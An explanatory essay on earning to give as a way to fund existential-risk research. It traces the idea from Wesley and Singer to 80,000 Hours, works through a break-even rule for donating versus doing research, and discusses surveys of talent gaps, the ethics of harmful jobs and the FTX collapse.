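# Earning to Give and the Funding of Existential-Risk Research

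## The proposal and the steps in its argument

Earning to give means choosing a job largely for its pay in order to donate a large share of it. The idea first became popular among people who gave to charities for the global poor. Some of its advocates then applied it to funding research that might lower the chance of human extinction.

Suppose a software engineer who worries about extinction has two job offers. A small research institute would pay her $70,000 a year to study the problem herself. A trading firm would pay her $300,000 a year, and she could give $120,000 of that to the institute and still live more comfortably than its researchers do. The proposal is that she should probably take the trading job.

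Her figures are invented, but people have made this choice. The Washington Post profiled Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old with a computer science degree from MIT who wrote software for a high-frequency trading firm to earn money to give away. Matt Wage, a philosophy student at Princeton, dropped a plan to study at Oxford and joined an arbitrage-trading firm because he thought he could give more as a trader than as a professor. He reported donating over $100,000 in 2013, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bioethicist Peter Singer Explains Why You Should Make Donations That Save Lives*.

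Every version of the argument uses the term "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. He meant it to cover some futures in which people survive. A pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

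Direct work means working on a problem oneself, as a researcher, official or founder, instead of paying others to do it. The engineer would be doing direct work at the institute, as would a civil servant who drafts rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* identifies research, government and nonprofit work as the promising kinds.

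Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the institute's second choice would do the research nine-tenths as well as the engineer. If the engineer took the post, all of the research would carry her name, but her counterfactual impact would be only the remaining tenth, plus whatever good the second choice did in another job.

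Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or the next worker, as opposed to the average. An institute may have spent its first million dollars very well but have no better use for another $100,000 than renting a larger office. Only the marginal value matters to a new donor, and in this case it is low even though the average is high.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one in a thousand chance of saving 50,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 lives. Expected value lets us compare this grant with other gambles, though the grant will actually save either 50,000 lives or none.

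### Where the proposal came from

John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, preached a version of earning to give in the eighteenth century. In his sermon *The Use of Money*, dated 1760, he told his hearers to gain all they could, save all they could and give all they could. He thought money left in the Bank of England rather than given away was no more useful than money thrown into the sea. He also said Christians must not gain by harming their health, breaking the law or hurting a neighbour. Conversable Economist's *John Wesley and the Origins of Earn to Give* (2022) quotes his ban on selling spirits as an example. Wesley was addressing people already in business, and did not tell preachers to leave the pulpit for better-paid work so that each could support two more preachers.

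Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", written during the civil war in East Pakistan in the early 1970s, made the duty to give far more demanding. Singer argued that people in rich countries must prevent suffering and death wherever they can without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. This principle settles how people should use the salary they have but leaves open whether they should seek a higher one.

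The philosopher Peter Unger took that further step in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012). Unger imagined a senior law professor who could leave her university for a corporate firm, enjoy her work less, earn far more and give most of it to save children's lives. He concluded that it is "seriously wrong" for many able academic lawyers not to make this move. He thought much the same was true of many economists, mathematicians and natural scientists. He told philosophers, who made up most of his readers, to find better-paid fields if they were not yet well established. Older philosophers might be allowed to stay, because they had few other marketable skills, but only if they gave up metaphysics for socially useful writing.

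Around 1998 a recent graduate asked Singer this question in a letter. *History of Earning to Give II* (2013) prints the letter and Singer's replies. The graduate was living on about $20 a month while volunteering for Food First, a charity concerned with world hunger, and had a six-figure job offer from the bank Chase Manhattan. He asked whether he should take the job if a small part of the salary would pay someone else to do the volunteering. Singer said yes, provided the graduate was strong enough not to become like his colleagues. The graduate also feared that a financial firm might do more damage to the poor than his donations could repair. Singer answered that one can reform an institution from inside.

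The letter comes close to stating the idea of counterfactual impact. Brian Tomasik stated it in 2006 in *Why Activists Should Consider Making Lots of Money*, an essay he has since revised on the website Reducing Suffering. He credited part of the idea to Jack Norris, a founder of the charity Vegan Outreach. Tomasik imagined Alice, who beats ten other applicants to a job at an advocacy group and is proud of her work there. She forgets that one of the ten would have done much of that work if she hadn't taken the job. If she became a large donor instead, most of her donations would not be replaced in her absence, because few high earners give away much of their income. Tomasik allowed for exceptions, including people with a rare talent for the work and causes too new to have anyone to hire.

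The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with the physician Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009, with 23 members who pledged at least a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity named after the number of hours in a working life. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) uses the same figure. The charity first used the term "professional philanthropy", until Tomasik proposed "earning to give" on a mailing list. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* argues that someone better suited to a high-paying job than to, say, preventing pandemics may contribute more to preventing them by donating. The charity has since steered most of its readers towards direct work.

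Existential risk entered this tradition by two routes. One was a series of changes to the Giving What We Can pledge, which *GWWC Pledge History* (2023) traces. In 2011 members pledged a tenth of their income to organisations fighting poverty in developing countries. In the first half of 2014 the wording widened to helping people in those countries "now and in the years to come", so members could give to existential-risk work if they thought it was the best way to help those people. By January 2015 the pledge was simply to improve the lives of others. This last change was controversial because some people feared it would dilute what the group stood for. But *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, the proposal to widen it, pointed out that some members already believed averting future catastrophes was the best way to help humanity, including people in poor countries.

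Other donors had started before the pledge. By June 2010 a website run by the Lifeboat Foundation was advertising a network for people who wanted relatively well-paid jobs to fund work on existential risk. Its organisers hoped that members' gifts would eventually provide a substantial fraction of the recipients' budgets. According to the announcement, *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network*, members compared careers and helped one another with job applications. The announcement named three possible recipients: the Lifeboat Foundation; the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005; and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that studied the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

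Luke Muehlhauser, the head of that last charity, stated the proposal most plainly in 80,000 Hours' *High impact interview 1* (2012). He said that in most cases a skilled person could reduce risk more by going into finance or software and donating than by working for an existential-risk organisation. Such organisations were short of money and had few jobs to offer. He thought a small team of elite mathematicians might make a serious attempt at the problem for as little as $5 million a year, which 42 donors like the engineer could cover. Muehlhauser's charity stood to receive the donations, so his advice needs checking. But he also acknowledged that the mathematicians he wanted might not exist, a constraint that money might not remove.

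### Seven premises

The engineer's case for taking the trading job depends on seven claims.

1. She achieves more by earning than by direct work. The EA Forum's *Earning to give* offers a rough test: could she earn enough to fund at least one worker as competent as herself?
2. The job does no wrong that spoils the gain. Wesley's rule against selling spirits belongs here, and so does the graduate's worry about the bank.
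3. A small cut in existential risk is worth a great deal. One donor cannot hope to remove such a risk. At best her money shaves a sliver off it, so the sliver has to be valuable.
4. The estimates are good enough to act on. Somebody has to judge how large the risk is and how far research would lower it. Asked for a way to measure his charity's effect, Muehlhauser conceded that existential risk has nothing like the quality-adjusted life year, the unit that health economists use to compare treatments.
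5. Research on the chosen risk beats other fields. The same 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested asteroid defence and nuclear disarmament as rivals for the money.
6. The chosen recipient can do the research. Good intentions do not guarantee this, and Muehlhauser admitted to a nagging worry that his own work might be raising the risk it was meant to lower.
7. The money adds to what would happen anyway. If a foundation would otherwise have filled the gap in the institute's budget, the engineer's cheque merely frees the foundation's money for its next-best use. The worry has grown as far larger donors have entered the field.

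In practice the premises affect one another. For example, if a foundation would have covered the budget anyway, earning looks worse compared with direct work, so a failure of premise 7 weakens premise 1. It is cleaner to read premise 1 as assuming that the money reaches capable people who would otherwise go without it, and to ask separately whether it does. On that reading, a person can consistently reject any one premise while accepting the other six. Unger's law professor satisfies premise 1 without having any view about extinction. A brilliant researcher might accept everything from premise 3 onwards and still be wrong to go into trading.

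The split that has mattered most in practice is between premises 3 and 6. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator, wrote that artificial intelligence carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. A reader argued that, for anyone who values total utility, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk would beat the most efficient charity for people alive today. Karnofsky agreed with the literal statement but replied that there was "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that existential-risk charities are the best ones to support. He had heard many proposals for reducing such risks and was not convinced that any of them would help.

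Karnofsky held to this position after a much longer review. In 2012 he described reducing catastrophic risks as a promising area for philanthropy but declined to recommend the institute, finding its arguments weak and its record thin. He suggested that donors set on the cause use a donor-advised fund, which commits money to charity now and leaves the choice of recipient for later. A donor who took this advice could keep the same job and cause but give to a different recipient. Muehlhauser disagreed with both criticisms of the institute, but *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* still presents two separate beliefs, that reducing existential risk is really important and that the institute is an important place to give.

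Not everyone kept the two apart. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the institute's supporters he had met relied mainly on the idea that, with so important a goal, even an infinitesimal chance of success was enough. That reasoning relies on premise 3 where the argument also needs premises 4 and 6. According to Karnofsky, the institute's most prominent figures rejected it. Doubts about recipients also came from within the donors' circle. In a comment on the announcement of the *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network*, one reader asked what the Lifeboat Foundation did besides collect names for its advisory boards.

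An argument that needs seven claims to be true can be weaker than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. That figure is too pessimistic about the engineer's choice, because most of the premises hold to a degree and some failures are easy to repair. If she loses faith in the institute, she can donate elsewhere. But if she decides after ten years of trading that she should have done the research herself, she cannot recover those years, although, as Tomasik points out, her savings would let her start working on the problem without waiting to be hired.

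## Earning money for research compared with doing research

The argument for earning starts from an old economics puzzle about a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen. If she spent that hour at her law firm and donated the pay, the kitchen could hire someone to serve for five hours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, used the puzzle in his 2009 essay *Money*.

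The lawyer should stay at the firm even if she is the better server. Suppose she fills twice as many bowls an hour as anyone the kitchen could hire. Her hour of serving is then worth two hired hours, but her hour of legal work still pays for five. Economists call this comparative advantage, an idea that comes from David Ricardo. The lawyer gives up far more in earnings for each bowl she fills than the hired server does.

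Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. People who cannot get paid for more hours of work may do better to volunteer. A lawyer can usefully donate legal work if the soup kitchen needs it and she sets aside a proper block of time. She may also need to spend an hour serving soup to stay motivated, though Yudkowsky thought she should then donate some of her pay as well. The first exception covers many salaried people, because their employers will not pay them for an extra hour. It matters less to the engineer with two job offers, who is choosing between whole salaries.

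But the lawyer's reasoning does not fully apply to the engineer. A soup kitchen can easily find servers, and one is about as good as another, whereas researchers vary much more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?*, most academic papers have only one citation, while the top 0.01% have over 1,000. Citations are a crude measure of value, but this spread is a reason not to assume that the engineer's donation will fund research as good as her own. The engineer also has to live on part of her salary, whereas the lawyer gives away everything she earns in the extra hour.

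Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston, has both earned money to donate and worked on research directly. 80,000 Hours compares his job at Google with running a nonprofit. On a salary of $250,000, he could donate half, enough to pay nearly two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each, and still live on almost twice what either of them earned. 80,000 Hours concedes that there may have been no good chief executives in his field who needed the money. In 2022 Kaufman left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is developing a way to detect new pandemics early by monitoring wastewater. He and his wife still donate, but much less, and they expect most of their impact to come from their work.

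### A break-even rule

Let s be the research the engineer would produce in a year at the institute, and r the research the runner-up for the post would produce. If she takes the post, the institute gets s. If she goes into trading, it gets r from the runner-up, plus whatever research her donation buys. Before counting her donation, the institute loses only s − r when she turns down the post, so earning beats direct work if her donation buys more research than that.

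Let D be her yearly donation and c the cost of employing a researcher for a year, including the desk and the administrator as well as the salary. Her donation buys D/c researcher-years. If each of them yields q units of research, earning wins when

(D/c) · q > s − r.

Suppose a researcher can either take a job at an institute or earn money elsewhere and donate $100,000 a year to research, where funding one researcher for a year costs $150,000. She would produce 1 unit of research a year, the runner-up for the job would produce 0.6, and the researcher funded by her donation, who ranks lower among the applicants, would produce 0.5. Her donation would fund (100,000/150,000) × 0.5 = 0.33 units, while taking the job would add 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 units, so she would contribute more by doing research. If she could donate $200,000 a year, she would fund 0.67 units and contribute more by earning.

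The two options are equal when D = c(s − r)/q, which here comes to $120,000. That happens to be what the engineer planned to give, so on these assumptions she could toss a coin. The break-even donation moves a long way when the assumptions about people change:

| Situation, with c = $150,000 and q = 0.5 | s − r | Break-even donation per year |
|---|---|---|
| The runner-up is nearly as good (s = 1, r = 0.9) | 0.1 | $30,000 |
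| The example above (s = 1, r = 0.6) | 0.4 | $120,000 |
| Nobody else could do the job (s = 1, r = 0) | 1.0 | $300,000 |
| She is exceptionally productive (s = 3, r = 0.6) | 2.4 | $720,000 |

An ordinary candidate for a popular research post can therefore contribute more by earning to give, even on a good but unremarkable salary, while an exceptional researcher would need a very large income for their donations to achieve more than their research.

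The rule also favors earning in more cases than the rough test of whether a donor could fund at least one worker as competent as herself. At $200,000, the engineer funds one and a third researchers who are each half as good as she is, so she fails the rough test, but earning is still the better choice under the rule. The test compares her donation with everything she would produce as a researcher, which is right only if the post would otherwise stay empty.

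The rule omits several things, including what the runner-up does after losing the job. Suppose he finds another post on the same problem and adds 0.3 units of research there. Taking the institute's post then adds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 units, slightly more than the 0.67 that $200,000 would buy. Similarly, if the researcher whom the donation pays would have studied the problem anyway at a university, q should include only the extra work that the money makes possible. D should include only donations that the engineer would not have made on a researcher's salary.

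The rule also considers one year in isolation, although experience in either job changes what a person can earn or contribute later. A new researcher may contribute little at first but be able to supervise others five years later. A trader's pay may rise just as quickly, and some of what she learns about statistics or management may be useful if she moves into research.

The engineer might also lose her job or get used to spending the money. When it started, 80,000 Hours was very worried that people would fail to donate, but it reports that over ten years it saw many stick to their plans, especially with the help of public pledges and like-minded friends. This is encouraging, but without a count of those who gave up, we can't tell how large the risk is. The engineer could at least redirect her donations if her chosen problem turned out to matter less than she thought.

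Finally, the rule assumes that somebody is available to hire. If an institute has the money for a research director but cannot find one, q is zero for that post, and a larger donation changes nothing. The main issue in the advice on earning to give has been how often this happens.

### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours heavily emphasised earning to give in its early years. Journalists liked the idea because it was controversial, and many readers concluded that it was the charity's main recommendation. In July 2015 MacAskill tried to correct them by reporting a straw poll of himself and three colleagues (80,000 Hours, 2015). The poll asked what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. The answers were 10%, 15%, 15% and 20%. MacAskill regretted how the charity had presented the idea, and wrote that he had not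 realised how firmly it would stick in people's minds.

Most of his reasons concerned changes in the supply of money. Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, generally reported that they were shorter of talent than of money. Some people earning to give could already pay several salaries each. The foundation Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. Research on making artificial intelligence safe had been extremely obscure a couple of years earlier, but now Elon Musk and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy were putting millions of dollars into it.

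MacAskill's other main reason was that many people want to do good only in a job they would enjoy anyway, and for some of them that job is well paid. These people will donate without much persuasion, so he thought someone willing to take any job should look at the careers they avoid. He still believed that, outside the movement, far too few altruistic people considered earning to give.

Hurford replied a month later in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, putting the right share closer to 50%, and perhaps as high as 80%. One of his reasons, which he called speculative, was how much money the movement's organisations could use per staff member. He and MacAskill, who had put the share at 15%, were answering somewhat different questions, since Hurford was thinking about the movement as a whole and MacAskill about the next graduate with no fixed preferences.

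MacAskill's follow-up, *Should you switch away from earning to give*, weakened the case for a large shift away from earning to give. Only 10% of people at the movement's main conference planned to earn to give in the long term, below the 15% he had suggested. Organisations that 80,000 Hours informally polled there said, on average, that they were only slightly shorter of people than of funding. MacAskill also worried about a movement depending heavily on one or a few donors.

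Two years later the reported shortage of people was much larger. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people from 17 organisations, most of them surveyed at a leaders' meeting in August 2017. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.5 and shortage of funding at 1.2. Eighteen of them estimated how much more good they would do with twice the money or twice the pool of applicants. Weighted by organisation size, the estimates averaged 28% for money and 49% for applicants.

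Survey respondents also estimated how large a donation would make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to anyone for three more years. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one, or roughly $83,000 and $333,000 per year lost. The engineer's $120,000 a year would more than cover the annual figure for a junior hire, but only about a third of the figure for a senior one.

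These prices probably make direct work look better than it is for a new applicant. The question was about staff whom the organisation had already chosen and trained, and the answers did not allow for hiring a replacement. Many respondents answered quickly, and some inverted one difficult ratio. The averages, $1.2 million and $7.6 million, were several times the medians because a few people named huge sums.

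A deeper problem with measuring people in dollars is that an organisation with no good use for more money will ask for a great deal of it in exchange for even a moderately useful employee. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on* raises this possibility, and notes that respondents could have avoided the problem by imagining that they passed the money on to another charity. It also explains why a group might price its staff very highly and still hire few people. Recruiting takes up the time of managers, who may have equally valuable work that nobody else can do.

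*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job* describes readers who took the new message too far and came to believe that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, or that the movement had no use for more money. 80,000 Hours believed neither. In April 2019 it added a note to the 2017 survey saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion. It now preferred to name the specific skills that each problem lacked. This was an improvement, because organizations in a field can turn away hundreds of junior applicants and still be unable to find a manager.

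The charity's current career review of earning to give, most of which dates from 2023, lists four conditions under which the path is "most worth considering". The first is that "you're a good fit for a higher-earning option". The second is that you want to "gain skills and career capital" (whatever puts you in a better position to have an impact later) to use in other work. The third is that "you're very uncertain about which problems are most pressing", since donations are easy to redirect. The fourth is that you want to help an area that is "more funding-constrained rather than talent constrained". These conditions fit the break-even rule fairly well, because a good fit for high earnings raises D, and a shortage of funds means donations can hire people who would otherwise have no post.

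The 2026 version of the charity's career guide describes earning to give "mostly as a baseline". It says many people could do good on the scale of saving 100 lives or more this way, but most of its readers could do better through research, government, communications or building organisations. It usually recommends earning to give to people who suit a well-paid career but not the other paths. However, it describes many organisations with plenty of keen applicants and no money to hire them, as well as many others that lack talent rather than funding.

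Todd, the charity's other founder, expressed a similar view in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview about careers and AI on The Cognitive Revolution. Asked which roles mattered most, he named technical research, government and policy, communications, and organisation-building, but not earning to give. He said that "there definitely is funding available" and that a really good new organisation could raise a lot quickly, although more money would still help.

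Holden Karnofsky sounded more favourable to donors in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the case for donating to work on AI was getting stronger, because there was more to do and it was awkward for a few very large funders to pay for everything. He worked at the AI company Anthropic and had helped run Open Philanthropy, and he gave these connections as an example of why some groups might need money from elsewhere. But he thought opportunities for direct work had improved too, so his view does not settle the comparison. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, guessed that for most people a direct role at an organisation desperate to hire them would beat earning to give. He added that many people could not get such a role and should seriously consider donating.

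### Which people are scarce

The best figures for s − r come from Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, which polled 25 people at a gathering for leaders of effective altruism's community-building organisations. Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and stated how much money would make them indifferent between their first and second choices. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They also stated how much money would make up for leaving the post empty, which averaged $272,222 for a junior post and $1.45 million for a senior one.

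On these averages, the gap between the two candidates is about a third of what the organisation gains by filling the post, so the runner-up provides roughly two-thirds of the first choice's value, close to the 0.6 in the worked example. The engineer could cover the junior gap with one year's donations and the senior gap with a little under four. Whether four years of donations is a good exchange depends on how long the senior hire would have stayed, which was not given in the question.

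These answers are rough. Individual valuations typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, the averages were higher than a typical answer, and several respondents found the questions hard to understand. The organisations also build a community, and a research institute might see bigger differences between its applicants. Even so, this survey is more useful than the 2017 survey to someone choosing a job, because its questions are about the applicant who would replace her.

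An organisation that is short of good managers can still have good uses for more money. The same respondents estimated how large a one-year grant their organisations could take before their spending became less than half as cost-effective as it already was. The median was $5 million, and the total for all the organisations was $86.25 million.

AI safety research is most short of people who can supervise others. MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It found that a senior researcher can guide only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, "even when funding exists". Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and turn away promising beginners whom they have no time to train. MATS has an interest in the subject because it raises money to train researchers,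 but the finding does not flatter it, since most of the people it trains are juniors.

Job advertisements support this. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Of these, 46% had an explicitly senior title and only 6% were open to people at the start of their careers. The sample is small and comes from a single day, and many senior jobs are never publicly advertised.

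A shortage of supervisors affects both sides of the break-even rule. It makes an experienced researcher hard to replace, so r is low and she should probably do the work herself. It also makes q low for a donor who wants to fund beginners, because her money does not create anyone to train them. A beginner who takes a junior post adds little at first, because somebody nearly as good would probably have filled it. But she needs that experience to become a supervisor, and she leaves out the value of her later work if she applies the rule only to her first year.

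More donations would help if organisations could use higher salaries to attract experienced people from industry, but pay cannot quickly create experience that few people have. When the 2017 survey asked why groups with money did not simply raise pay until they could hire, respondents gave a wide range of answers. In the MATS interviews, employers put great weight on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. They also valued research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions without constant guidance. Outsiders hired at high salaries may lack both the contacts and the research taste.

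Founders may also be in short supply, but the evidence for this is thinner. Todd thought new organisations could fill important gaps, and that a nonprofit founder could sometimes start with a gap and a willing funder. He also warned that entrepreneurial people undervalue joining a group that already works well, because making it 5% more effective feels less satisfying than starting something new. The balance may be moving towards founders, judging by the MATS interviews, in which most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. Donors can pay such people's salaries, but more money may not lead to new research ideas.

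The engineer's own skills may be among the scarce ones. Todd reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had about 20 useful projects in mind but only enough engineers for two or three. A year earlier, Wiblin had mentioned that METR was asking for donations. 80,000 Hours recommends asking the organisation directly whether it would rather hire the applicant or receive her donations. If METR would rather hire her than receive $120,000 a year, she has a good reason to turn down the trading firm.

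## Earning the money in a harmful or hazardous job

The engineer's trading firm might do harm that cancels out some of the good her donations do. In his paper on replaceability, MacAskill argued that it is often better to earn and donate in a "morally controversial" job than in a blameless one that pays less. His examples of controversial jobs included working for petrochemical companies, for the arms industry or for traders who speculate on wheat. He did not defend "reprehensible" jobs, such as contract killing or drug dealing.

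### The replaceability argument

MacAskill imagines Sophie, an altruistic graduate who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. The company speeds up climate change, but plenty of people want the job, so the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide if she turned it down. It might emit slightly less if she took the job, because she cares about the damage and her replacement probably wouldn't. However, most of her donations would not be made if someone else took the job.

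Suppose the job does 100 units of harm a year whoever holds it, and Sophie's donations do 40 units of good. Her work and donations together do 60 units of net harm, but her taking the job makes the world 40 units better off, because the harm would have happened anyway. MacAskill thinks well-informed victims of climate change would ask her to take the job.

The wheat trader is a harder case, because she would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. MacAskill replies that she does not intend the harm. He compares her to someone who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. He thinks that if she does as much damage as her replacement would, her donations must do far more good than her trading does harm.

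The argument works best when the number of jobs is fixed and equally good applicants are queuing for them. In the textbook model of a labour market, one person's refusal pushes wages up a little, which attracts some new workers but also leads employers to cut some posts. The share of a job that disappears is

E_d / (E_d + E_s),

where E_d is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when wages rise by 1%, and E_s is the percentage by which the supply of workers grows. If E_d is 0.5 and E_s is 1.5, each refusal removes a quarter of a job. Sophie then adds 25 units of harm by accepting, and her net contribution falls from 40 units to 15. If E_d and E_s are equal, she adds 50 units of harm and should refuse.

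Sophie's skill could also add to the harm, since the company presumably hired her because it expected her to do the job better than the runner-up. MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who saved 1,200 Jews with the profits of Nazi munitions factories that he deliberately ran badly. But Schindler was in charge, and an employee who works badly on purpose is unlikely to earn the bonuses she means to give away.

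Where the runner-up goes next also matters, as it does at the institute. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, pointed out that each hire sets off a chain of replacements, so comparing Sophie with one other applicant is too simple. If the runner-up joins another oil company instead, Sophie's decision may have added an engineer to the industry.

Todd's charity, 80,000 Hours, later withdrew its simplest version of the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologised for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this to partly defend harmful jobs. He wrote that when a job does a lot of harm, half of that harm is still a lot, even if the other half would have happened anyway.

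*If you want to do the most good*, a 2015 post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability would allow a well-meaning person to take any job, provided that someone equally capable is willing to do it. MacAskill had said that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do a reprehensible job, and that doing one would discredit earning to give. The post replies that many people who do terrible things think well of themselves, such as the drug lord Pablo Escobar, who built houses and schools.

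In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggested a clearer limit. Replaceability can count when a job does harm indirectly, but not when the work itself grossly violates people's rights, as a hit man's does. The post's author answered with an example of ten hit men who together murder a victim by each giving him a dose of poison too small to kill on its own. Chappell's limit handles most jobs well, but this example is awkward for anyone who contributes a small part to a large danger.

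### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

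On a simple count of consequences, George should accept the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. George makes weapons if he takes the job, whereas refusing it means failing to stop someone else from making them. Williams objected that a theory treating these as equivalent holds people responsible for too much, including other people's actions. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains this objection under his name for the doctrine, "negative responsibility".

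Williams thought that consequences can sometimes justify doing harm. In his other famous case, a captain is about to shoot twenty prisoners but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But the answer would be obvious if only the number of deaths mattered, and Williams didn't think it was.

MacAskill accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks most graduates are unlike George. Many have no deep objection to finance or oil. Others object because such work usually harms people, and MacAskill thinks this objection is mistaken when the job is the best way to help those same people. He points to Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx's research. But Engels's firm would have carried on much the same without him, which few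 people would say of a leading weapons chemist's work.

MacAskill has since co-written much stricter advice for 80,000 Hours. *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* tells readers not to take a job for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm. Its tentative list of jobs to avoid includes weapons development, which would cover George's case, and work that makes financial firms highly risky.

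Some of its reasons are about consequences. A harmful job can damage the worker's reputation and character, make it more acceptable for others to take similar jobs, and discredit any movement she belongs to. People also tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they stand to gain money or status. Williams had warned against relying too much on side effects like these, because philosophers sometimes invoke implausible ones to reach a respectable answer.

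80,000 Hours also argues, apart from any side effects, that consequentialists should allow for the possibility that they are wrong. Consequentialism is the view that only the results of an action matter morally, and in a survey of 931 professional philosophers, only 23.6% accepted or leaned towards it.

For difficult cases, 80,000 Hours suggests comparing the benefits with the harms. It reads the philosophical literature as roughly allowing serious harm when the benefits are 100 times larger, though people with different moral views might accept 10 times or demand more than 1,000. Benefits two to five times larger may be enough if the harm is a side effect. When the benefits are less than 100 times larger, it also asks whether the victims consented and whether the arrangement exploits anyone.

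80,000 Hours applied this test to a financial worker who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. It estimated that the donation does as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, while an average job in finance costs the economy roughly $70,000, so the benefits are more than 50 times the harms. The engineer cannot use this ratio, because nobody has measured how much good a dollar of extinction research does. But her job probably passes on other grounds. If her firm makes its money from other frequent traders, they know the risks, and 80,000 Hours compares beating them to winning money from a friend at poker. Selling people mortgages they cannot afford would be different, because it involves deceiving them.

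### Whether donors keep giving

A job can also change what a person wants, as Singer warned the graduate with the bank offer. MacAskill shares this worry and suggests that donors announce their plans publicly, so that giving up would embarrass them, or even bind themselves with a legal deed. They could also try a high-paying job for a year or two to see how it affects them.

The best figures on how long people keep giving come from Giving What We Can. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59% of people who had pledged a tenth of their income recorded donations with the charity in their first year. The share fell to about 30% after five years, then seemed to level off. Those who kept recording donations gave fairly stable amounts, averaging about $8,500 a year. In its previous evaluation, the charity had concluded that the average pledger's giving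 held steady or rose.

Some pledgers who do not report donations may still be giving, because the charity does not require reports, but its recent surveys found no clear sign that most of them were. Whitfield's estimate of lifetime giving amounts to about 10 years of recorded donations over a 35-year working life, and he adds 14% for unrecorded donations.

If the engineer followed the same pattern, her planned donations of $120,000 a year would average about $41,000 a year over her career. That is well below the $120,000 she needed to match direct work in the earlier example, but above the $30,000 she needed if the runner-up was nearly as good. She would probably give more than this, because someone who chooses a career in order to donate has made a bigger commitment than most pledgers. *More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) found lower drop-out rates among people highly involved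 in effective altruism. Researchers leave their field too, so she should apply a discount to both careers.

These figures combine pledgers in all kinds of jobs, so they do not show that high pay makes people selfish. Testing that would require comparing traders with equally committed people who took ordinary jobs.

### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most prominent person to say he was earning to give. He studied physics at MIT and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and two years later he started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Exame's *Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026), he presented his career as a way to get rich and fund good causes, and FTX was valued at $32 billion in January 2022.

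In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which supported work on existential risk. That November, customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, could not withdraw their money, and the company collapsed. The Future Fund's staff resigned, saying they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the businesses that funded it. Many of the grants it had promised were never paid.

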